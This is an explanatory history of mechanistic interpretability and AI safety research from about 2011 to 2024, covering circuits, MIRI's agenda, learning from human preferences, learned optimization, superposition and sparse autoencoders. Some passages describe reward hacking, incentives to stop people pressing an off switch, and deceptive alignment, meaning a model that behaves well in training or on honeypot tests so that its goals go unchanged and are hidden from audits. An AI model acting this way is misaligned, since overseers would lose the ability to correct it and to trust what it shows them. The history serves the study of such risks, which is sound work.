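
The comparison gives a good reason to study weights instead of testing inputs. A junk filter with twenty signs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, but if it is a weighted sum, twenty weights and an offset describe how it handles all of them. Programmers can understand software with far more possible inputs because the code is a short description of its behavior. Olah hoped the same would be true of weights, and pointed out that saliency maps avoid the problem of too many inputs by describing behavior only around one input.

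It also shows why features matter so much. An instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for. Likewise, a weight of 1.2 in the junk filter makes sense only to someone who knows it belongs to the word "prize".

A reverse engineer who takes apart an ordinary binary knows that somebody wrote the program, probably with separate functions and variables that each had a purpose. The engineer also knows how compilers work, and can compile the recovered code to check whether it behaves the same way. Nobody wrote a neural network's weights, so there may be no tidy program to recover. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah acknowledged that "there was never anything like source code in the middle" and said he did not expect to end up with something like Python. "The weights are the code," he said,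 and the difficult part was working out what they connect.

In hand-written software, people edit the source code to change the program and read it to find out what the program does. For neural networks, Karpathy used "source code" to mean the dataset and the architecture, which programmers edit to change the network. Olah wanted something people could read to find out what the network does.

Without an original, researchers also have nothing to compare their account with. They can test it by changing weights and checking predictions, or by building a circuit by hand, as they did for curves. This makes the work more like biology than like decompiling a program, and *Zoom In* draws its analogies more from cells and microscopes than from software. Researchers also have no settled definition of a feature. Olah said in the talk that he had no very compelling one, although he thought such confusion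 could be productive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, still described the aim as a complete account of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

### Two groups with the same questions

When Olah's colleagues turned to language models, other researchers had been studying how such models work inside for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of both groups in *Mechanistic?*. They come from the older group, which grew out of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

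Researchers in natural language processing began publishing detailed studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar around 2016. Many of these studies had trouble finding an audience until a workshop called BlackboxNLP started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. One of the researchers' main tools was the probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information in some form, though the network may not use it. Probes had a problem much like that of saliency maps. In badly designed experiments, they seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by making better comparisons and by changing the internal activity to see whether the output changed.

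The newer group, which called its work mechanistic interpretability, formed around the articles by Olah and his colleagues. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many members came from outside language processing or even machine learning, and often joined because they thought that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

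As a result, each group missed much of what the other was doing. When the newer group began to publish at conferences, members of the older one complained that it was rediscovering their results. In 2023 Jacob Andreas of MIT joked on Twitter about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper left out about five years of research, including better methods for comparison. A popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Two teams had already used the technique on neural networks in 2020.

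Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in who gets credit, but the publication dates support them on this example. They also credit the newer group with making the subject popular. In vision, the field of *Zoom In*, tracing circuits through weights differed more clearly from what most interpretability researchers were doing.

### What drove the change

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has said more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were attracting growing criticism. That criticism is less likely to be why he began studying circuits. He had been making images of neurons since 2015, and he began studying weights in the same year that Adebayo and colleagues published their tests of saliency maps, but there is no sign that one led to the other. The distinction between mechanistic and saliency methods did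 not last, because researchers who call their work mechanistic have gone back to using gradients to measure what matters in a network.

Other people's indifference seems to have affected how Olah's team argued. *Zoom In* describes "some anxiety in the interpretability community that we aren't taken very seriously", and replies that scientists neglected the microscope for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. Olah recalled in his talk that a colleague of many years had told him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". The team may have emphasized claims that others could test partly to answer such people. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic and employs Olah, remembers a different obstacle, which was that most people had long thought these networks impossible to understand.

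Olah talks most about curiosity. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he asked listeners to imagine that someone had found a binary on the internet in 2012 that could do everything neural networks do. "Everybody would be rushing to go and try and reverse engineer" it, he said. In a forum post about *Zoom In*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported Olah's view that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and put understanding first. In his talk, Olah said he was moved most by the belief that networks are full of beautiful structure.

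He also gave a safety reason in the same talk, as he had by 2019. He hoped researchers might one day be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing, because it has no features that would take part in doing it. Norvig's warning that people often make up their reasons afterwards applies to researchers too, so these statements can't show how much each motive mattered. But curiosity fits what the team chose to study, since someone concerned only with safety would have had little reason to spend thousands of hours on how a network recognizes curves and dogs.

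Concern about AI safety better explains the field's later growth. Charities concerned with AI risks have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and a training program for safety researchers became a common way into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the field could lose some of its people and funding if safety researchers stopped believing in the work.

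## How AI safety research adapted to programs nobody had written, 2011 to 2020

For most of the 2010s, AI safety researchers tried approaches other than mechanistic interpretability, though they later brought money and people into that field. Around 2011, some of them hoped that developers would build advanced AI from methods people could inspect. As neural networks improved, one group tried to work out the theory of a safe AI before anyone built one, and others looked for ways to give a neural network the right goal. Most of them worried less about being unable to read a network than about being unable to write down what people want, a worry Wiener had raised in 1960. A detailed case for looking inside networks as a safety method appeared in 2019.

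### Methods that people can inspect

In 2011 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky began circulating a book chapter on the ethics of AI. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. The published version, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), opens with the example of a bank that uses a learned program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program never sees anyone's race. Even so, the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the program is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it penalizes people who were born or used to live in poor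 areas.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted programs to be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful, but they did not expect inspection to make a very capable program predictable. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. They could only be confident that its moves would tend to win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the same would be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Since nobody could check its behavior in every situation, its makers would have to verify what it was trying to do. This problem is not specific to learned software, since people wrote most of Deep Blue by hand.

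In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, gathered the engineering case for transparency. According to what he called a common view, testing a black box gives some confidence in it, but inspecting it as well gives people more ways to check it. But as Breiman had found, the most powerful methods are often the hardest to inspect. Muehlhauser quoted safety engineers who distrusted neural networks because they were hard to inspect, and he ranked programs built from logical rules among the most transparent. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent. In a footnote, he mentioned a technique that Olah and others later developed, which finds the input that most activates a given neuron.

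Muehlhauser had doubts about this view. When he announced *Transparency in safety-critical systems* on LessWrong, he invited readers to find out which parts of it were wrong. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a learned model with 200 parts, but he wasn't sure the same would be true with 100,000 of each. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency came from the tools people use to examine it. If much of it did, better tools might make an opaque network readable without changing how the network works.

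Two months later, MIRI's leaders discussed strategy with three outsiders, including Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (MIRI, 2014). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant says that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that someone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different. So people at MIRI already thought advanced AI would probably be learned software when they chose to work on mathematics instead.

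### Theory before practice

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein call an AI smarter than people "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that no amount of testing can establish this. In a 2002 experiment, a search program that had to design a circuit to produce a regular signal instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant.

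Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a mathematical account of the problem an intelligent system is supposed to solve. They took computer chess as their example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers knew from the description what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein accepted, as LeCun later did, that inventions often come before theory, but they thought that where mistakes could kill people, it was "crucial that the theory come first".

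A person may have every line of a long program and still be unsure of its output. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. One of MIRI's research problems was to find rules for reasoning well under this kind of uncertainty.

Another problem is how to design a system that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI system gets 10 points for finishing a task. If shutting down earns it 5 points, it does best by keeping people away from the off switch, and if shutting down earns it 15, it does best by getting someone to press the switch. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed making the two outcomes equal in value. This removes both incentives but leaves the system with no reason to keep the switch working.

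In a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein warned that systems "built from poorly understood heuristics" might become superintelligent for reasons nobody quite understood, and thought it unlikely that anyone could then align them. Their complaint was that nobody had a theory of intelligence, which is close to a complaint about opacity but would apply equally to a hand-written program full of tricks that happened to work.

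Soares and Fallenstein accepted that one part of an aligned AI would have to be learned. Nobody can write a rule that recognizes cats in images, but people can write a program that learns to, and the two researchers thought the same was true of human intentions. They also saw that such a program could learn the wrong rule. If the training examples show happy people labeled good and suffering people labeled bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. An AI that learned this rule might build smiling puppets. They wanted programs that could detect such ambiguities in their examples and ask people to resolve them.

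MIRI also gave some attention to neural networks. Taylor and colleagues (2016) published its second research agenda, for advanced systems that resemble existing machine learning. The agenda's eight research areas aimed either to specify goals better or to limit the damage when a goal is slightly wrong. One area was how to train a system so that an overseer can tell how well it has performed.

### Five problems with a cleaning robot

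In June 2016 six researchers, most of them at Google, OpenAI or universities, tried to make AI safety an ordinary subject within machine learning. Amodei and Olah, both then at Google Brain, were the lead authors, and Steinhardt was one of the other four. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning harm that the designers of a system did not intend. The team thought that scenarios about superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation, so it used a fictional office-cleaning robot:

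| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | knock over a vase to finish faster | the goal leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | close its eyes so that it sees no mess | the goal has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | throw away somebody's phone | people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | learning requires experiments |
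| Distributional shift | use harsh factory cleaners in an office | the world differs from the training data |

An engineer can penalize a robot for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Penalizing every change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory. That measure counts a button that cuts the power to a million homes as one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

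The last problem, distributional shift, also affects the junk filter. Suppose a filter misjudges 10% of messages with links and 1% of the rest. If 20% of the training mail has links, the filter misjudges 2.8% of that mail. At a company where 60% of the mail has links, it misjudges 6.4%. Engineers can calculate this without labeling any of the company's mail, as long as the right answer for a given message has not changed. If criminals start hijacking the accounts of users' friends, some messages that would once have been legitimate are now junk, and unlabeled mail won't reveal that. Amodei and colleagues warned that methods that assume the right answers stay the same can fail silently.

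Amodei and colleagues drew on the work of engineers who maintained learned software. They cited Sculley's 2014 paper on technical debt for its list of ways machine-learning systems break the kind of "contract" that programmers expect of a software component. They thought the most important failure was that a learned system is guaranteed to work well only on data like its training data, a condition that is hard to check and seldom holds.

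"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not include transparency among its five problems. It gave the subject one line near the end, in a list of related topics that also included privacy, fairness and security: "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" At least two of the four works cited there were by Olah, a coauthor of the paper, so the team knew the subject well. The paper called research on these topics urgent and promising but left it to others. It also praised a project that had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but said such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning. Katz and colleagues proved their first results about the ACAS Xu networks the following year.

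Amodei and Steinhardt had met MIRI's leaders in 2013, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contrasts its approach with MIRI's work, which it describes as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. It credits informal posts by Steinhardt and another co-author, Paul Christiano, as inspiration. The timing also reflected rapid progress in training by reward, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI research signed by 8,600 people, all of which the paper mentions. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, paid for Christiano's part.

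*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list of problems to introduce the subject, alongside a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that had added monitoring.

### Christiano's "prosaic" AI

In November 2016, Christiano, then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most direct argument for working on learned AI. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that could do what people do but was built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would make it by scaling up existing methods, most likely training by reward. He put the chance of this above 10%, partly because learning methods with plenty of data and computing power had for thirty years done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. Sutton drew the same lesson in 2019, though nothing indicates that he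 took it from Christiano.

Christiano argued that safety researchers would save little effort by waiting until they know what advanced AI looks like. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, work that prepares for it now has a 25% chance of being useful, so knowing the design in advance would make researchers at most four times as productive. He also argued that if AI arrives soon, which is when early work would matter most, it will probably resemble existing systems.

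Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show a problem has no solution, since someone may find an approach nobody has considered. If the problem was impossible to solve, he wanted to know early, because companies and governments would then have to agree not to build such systems.

Christiano worried mainly about the goal a system was trained to pursue, rather than the opacity of its network. Training by reward needs a score that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit, and nobody knew how to turn people's wishes into such a score. A system trained to maximize a company's profit would serve the shareholders only while they could control its hardware and its reward.

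Paul Christiano worried about reasoning that people can't follow. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagined an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a particular way and gives an "inscrutable argument about physics". People can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse and give up many of the things the AI could do for them. Being able to read the network's weights would help only if people could also understand the physics.

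### Learning what people want from pairs of clips

In 2017 Christiano joined OpenAI, where he eventually led the team working on aligning language models, according to Filan (2021). That June, he and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a way to train a system toward a goal that nobody can write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses two neural networks, a policy that selects the system's actions and a reward model that estimates how much a person would like them.

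At first the policy moves a simulated robot roughly at random. The program picks two clips of the robot, each lasting one to two seconds, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says they can't be compared. The reward model learns to give higher totals to the clips people choose, and the policy learns to act in ways the reward model scores highly. As the policy improves, the person sees new clips and the reward model keeps learning.

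The reward model, *r̂*, gives a number to each moment of a clip. The probability that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the two totals:

*P*(1 preferred to 2) = e^(Σ*r̂*₁) / (e^(Σ*r̂*₁) + e^(Σ*r̂*₂))

Suppose the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e), or 73%. This applies the formula that turned the junk filter's score into a probability to the difference between the totals. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and gradient descent adjusts the reward model's weights to raise the second total and lower the first.

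People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption caps the predicted probability that a person will prefer one clip to another at 95%, however far apart the clips' total predicted rewards are. They usually trained three reward models and showed people the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. This was a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

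In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. Nobody had to define a backflip or be able to demonstrate one with the robot's body. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

The team also tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which it hid from the program. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training with the real score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program did well on some but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better in the racing game Enduro than a program trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. The comparisons for a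 game took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

As a result, the specification was now learned. The first message filter's specification was a sentence, "never flag a known sender", that anyone could read and dispute, while the backflip's was the reward model, another network whose weights nobody wrote. Engineers could read neither the program nor the standard used to judge it in training. Christiano and colleagues said they did the work because many goals are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". They did not cite opacity as a reason, and their method added a second opaque network.

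A learned specification can be wrong in ways that a policy will exploit. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for the game Pong penalized losing points but did not reward scoring them. The policy then sometimes repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this because people could see the new behavior and rate it lower.

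People can also judge only what they see. The usual scores for the robot tasks penalize forceful joint movements, and the team removed that penalty because the force isn't visible in a clip. OpenAI described a worse case, in which a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake.

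Karpathy read a draft of the paper at least five months before he published *Software 2.0*. So he knew of an example of people programming by judging behavior, but there is no evidence that it shaped his essay. OpenAI later used the same method to train language models to follow instructions.

### Assurance, and a search for other foundations

DeepMind's safety team first divided the subject into specification and robustness problems. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of simple games in which a program moves around a grid. Each game gives the program a reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designers want. If the reward and the hidden score differ, the game tests a specification problem. For example, the reward might count only how quickly the program reaches the exit, while the hidden score also subtracts points for blocking somebody's path.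 If the two are the same but the program can still fail, for instance because the grid has changed since training, the game tests robustness.

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others at DeepMind added a third category, assurance, in a post that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Assurance means being able to monitor and control a system while it runs. The post included interpretability in this category because AI systems process data very differently from people. A medical system, for example, should ideally explain its diagnosis so that a doctor can check the reasoning before acting. DeepMind was now treating transparency as part of AI safety, two years after *Concrete Problems* had left it to others.

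Most of DeepMind's own plan still concerned specification. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed to extend the method behind the backflip to much harder tasks. It assumes that networks can learn people's intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that they can learn to distinguish cats from dogs and so can probably learn other fuzzy concepts too. The analogy is weaker than it looks because photographs of cats don't change in response to the network, while a policy trained to maximize a reward model will find the situations that the model overrates, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples.

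MIRI instead sought to replace the method that produced opaque programs. In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Nate Soares, by then its executive director, announced that MIRI was looking for a different basis for optimization, one that could replace gradient descent and would make programs transparent and easier to align from the start. Opacity was now an explicit reason for the search. Soares added that MIRI was not trying to beat modern machine learning on computing efficiency. It is unclear why developers would then have switched to MIRI's alternative, since AlexNet and its successors had spread because they performed better.

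MIRI explained in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) that it had decided to keep new results private by default, so outsiders could not judge the work. In December 2020 MIRI said that progress had been limited and that it was moving away from this research.

### Learned programs with goals of their own

All these attempts to specify a goal relied on the assumption that a system trained toward the right goal would pursue it. In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors questioned that assumption in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training selects a program because it scores well. If the task is complicated, the program that scores best may work by searching for plans that achieve some goal. Nobody chooses that goal directly, and it may differ from the one used in training.

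Suppose engineers train a robot to find the exits of mazes, and every exit in training has a green sign above it. A robot that looks for exits and one that looks for green signs will get the same scores in training. In a building with a green sign above a stairwell, the second robot will go down the stairs, perhaps very skillfully. Changing the reward would not have prevented this error, because the robot was already being rewarded correctly for finding exits.

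Evolution is the standard comparison. Soares and Fallenstein observed that people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to reproduction do not start objecting to contraceptives. Selection favored people who had children, but it gave them other desires, which led to children in the conditions of the time.

Hubinger and his co-authors called the match between people's intentions and the training goal "outer alignment", and the match between the training goal and the learned program's own goal "inner alignment". The most worrying possibility they described was a program that understands it is in training, behaves well to keep engineers from changing it, and pursues its own goal once they start using it. They did not claim that any existing system did this, and in 2019 the argument was almost entirely theoretical.

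The paper gave safety researchers a stronger reason to look inside networks, although it started from how training selects programs rather than how hard they are to read. Whether a program searches for ways to achieve a goal depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Two programs can behave identically in every test and still have different goals. More careful trials, LeCun's answer to the asthma rule, might therefore not be enough, because a program that behaved well only during tests would pass them.

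### Looking inside as a safety check

In November 2019 Hubinger published an account of Olah's views on AGI safety, based on their conversations. In that account, Olah saw opacity as the central problem and proposed reverse engineering as the solution, suggesting several ways it could help.

The simplest approach was to audit a network before using it. Engineers would examine what it had learned, and if they found a dangerous goal, they could discard the network and train another. Hubinger compared this to a mulligan, a second try at a golf shot. The engineers who looked at the pneumonia graphs had done something similar, but they had 56 labeled curves to read.

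Olah also thought engineers could use what they saw to give feedback during training on how a network reaches its answers, and not only on the answers. He hoped that understanding networks would lead researchers to design them deliberately instead of trying things until the score improved. People might also use a powerful network as a kind of microscope. They would train it to make predictions, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, without letting the network act.

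One objection was that networks might become harder to understand as they become more capable. Olah was more hopeful. He thought image-recognition networks had become easier to interpret as they improved, because better networks learn cleaner concepts, closer to the ones people use. He expected this to continue until networks reached about human ability, after which they might use concepts that people don't have. The evidence that better networks were easier to interpret came from a few image networks, and *Zoom In*, his team's detailed study of one of them, appeared only the following March.

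An audit also has to be reliable when most networks are dangerous. Suppose an audit catches 90% of networks with dangerous goals and never rejects a good one. If half of all trained networks are dangerous, five of every 55 that pass, or about 9%, will be dangerous. If 99% are dangerous, about 91% of those that pass will be too, so engineers who keep training new networks until one passes will usually end up with a dangerous one that the audit missed. The audit would be even less reliable if a network hid its goals. In 2019 nobody could estimate how often training would produce a dangerous goal or how often an audit would find it.

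## How reverse engineering became a laboratory programme, 2021 to 2024

In 2019, Olah's case for auditing networks rested on studies of image recognition. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each split the internal activity of one of their own commercial language models into millions of features, and Google DeepMind had a team doing similar work. OpenAI had found that its features left out much of what the model could do.

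### The people who left OpenAI

Around the end of 2020, Olah and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Most interpretability research at OpenAI then stopped, according to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton posted in August 2022. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but most of them moved on to other subjects.

By Hilton's estimate, OpenAI still had about 30 people working on alignment and about 100 working on making models more capable. Hilton also thought that its leaders mostly let researchers choose their own directions. If so, interpretability lapsed because the person who wanted to lead it had left, without leaders having to decide against it. Hilton has since become far more critical of the company, and in March 2026 warned readers that its leaders tend to make misleading statements. But Hilton was in a good position to make the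 claim about interpretability, since it concerned what close colleagues were working on.

The work continued at Anthropic almost at once, on text instead of images. The company's first paper about circuits in language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), came out that December. Dario Amodei and several other founders were among its 25 authors.

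### "Underinvested" and "a big, risky bet"

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out a plan for aligning advanced AI in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They would train models on human feedback, the method behind the simulated backflip. They would train other models to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, and they would eventually have AI systems do alignment research. They had some evidence for the second idea, because people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments on them.

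All three parts of the plan concern a model's output. Interpretability comes up only in the discussion of the plan's limitations, where Leike, Schulman and Wu named it as one of two areas in which OpenAI was "currently underinvested" and invited suitable readers to apply for a job.

The following March, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the subject a much larger role. It supposed that the company's other safety methods had succeeded, so that its models passed even very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests that tempt them to misbehave. The models might pass because they were safe, or because they were "deceptively aligned" and only pretending to be safe, as Hubinger and his co-authors had feared. Anthropic thought it nearly impossible to tell these cases apart by other means, and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

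It called reverse engineering a "big, risky bet", made in the hope that people could one day search a language model for unsafe parts, much as they review code.

Reverse engineering was one of Anthropic's six lines of safety research. The company thought that using AI to help supervise other AI might be the most promising way to train models more capable than people, and it said it would change direction if other work looked better.

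OpenAI returned to the subject in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and by then OpenAI's chief scientist. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and to check it by automatically searching for bad behavior and "problematic internals". They would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether their checks caught them. Such experiments could begin to show how often an audit finds a dangerous goal, though only for goals that researchers had planted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about the announcement, Leike named mechanistic interpretability as one of three ways he expected AI to help solve alignment.

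OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem over four years. That computing power was reportedly worth billions of dollars (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). Because the promise was based on what OpenAI already had, the share would shrink as the company acquired more. If its supply grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%. OpenAI did not say how much of this computing power would go to interpretability.

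### Why single neurons were hard to read

A code reviewer has to start with parts whose meaning is clear, but most neurons in a language model have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small Anthropic model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). An engineer who saw this neuron activate could not tell which of the four had triggered it.

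Olah's team had suggested superposition as an explanation in 2020. This is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether this could happen by training tiny networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it. When a network had two numbers for five features and all five were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

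A network that stores three features in two numbers shows how this works. Each feature has its own pair of numbers, and the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores the sum of the pairs for the features that are present. To read a feature, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the two results.

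| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B and C | After negative values become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the usual threshold at zero removes that interference. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely.

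The arrangement is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in about three inputs out of 10,000, and the squared error, summed over the three features, averages about 0.00015. A network that gave A and B a number each and ignored C would have an error of about 0.01, more than sixty times as much. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error rises to 0.56. Dropping C and always outputting 0.5 for it is then better, with an error of 0.25.

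Language is full of rare features, since any particular person or place is absent from most sentences. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models contain information about people whose names each make up less than a millionth of the text. A model with a separate neuron for each of these people would need an enormous number of neurons, nearly all of them inactive at any moment.

In the tiny networks, the researchers knew what the features were because they had invented them. They thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks, and other researchers challenged the superposition hypothesis in 2026. The original researchers were interested in it largely for practical reasons. Olah's hope of ruling out harmful behavior depended on listing all of a model's features, and if superposition is common, listing its neurons is not enough.

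One remedy was to train a model in which each neuron had one meaning, much as Rudin wanted models to be readable from the start. Bricken and colleagues spent a lot of time on this and gave up. They eliminated superposition by forcing networks to use very few neurons at once, but single neurons still responded to several things.

A network with one neuron, which is either on or off, illustrates why training can favor neurons that respond to more than one cue. The network sees one of four equally common cues, and each cue determines the next word. If the neuron turns on only for the first cue, the network predicts that word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two cues, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it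 favors the neuron that responds to two cues.

### Sparse autoencoders

That left the option of training an ordinary model and finding its features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from records of the first one's activity. It turns each record *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one learned direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength. If every direction has a length of one, training minimizes

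‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt record. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the autoencoder's use of features and is scaled by λ.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could not find the right features even in the triangle. The stored numbers (1, 0) could mean A at strength 1, or A at strength 2 together with B and C at strength 1 each, because B and C add up to (−1, 0). Both answers rebuild the stored numbers exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate strengths. With λ at 0.2, it gives A a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the error it introduces.

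The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate each feature most and proposes a name, which may be wrong.

The method also came from outside the large companies. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues presented it in September 2023 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues published their own paper in October and acknowledged Cunningham's as independent work begun in response to Anthropic's toy models.

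### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with about the simplest language model they did not understand, a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion records of its activity and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which this feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. No neuron responded to Arabic in the same way, and the closest match responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test saliency maps, and trained an autoencoder on the result. They could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from those for single words, so the Arabic feature and others like it probably reflected something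 the model had learned.

The number of features, however, depended on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third, which puzzled the researchers at first, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. More features gave a more detailed account, but the researchers could not tell when the list of features was complete.

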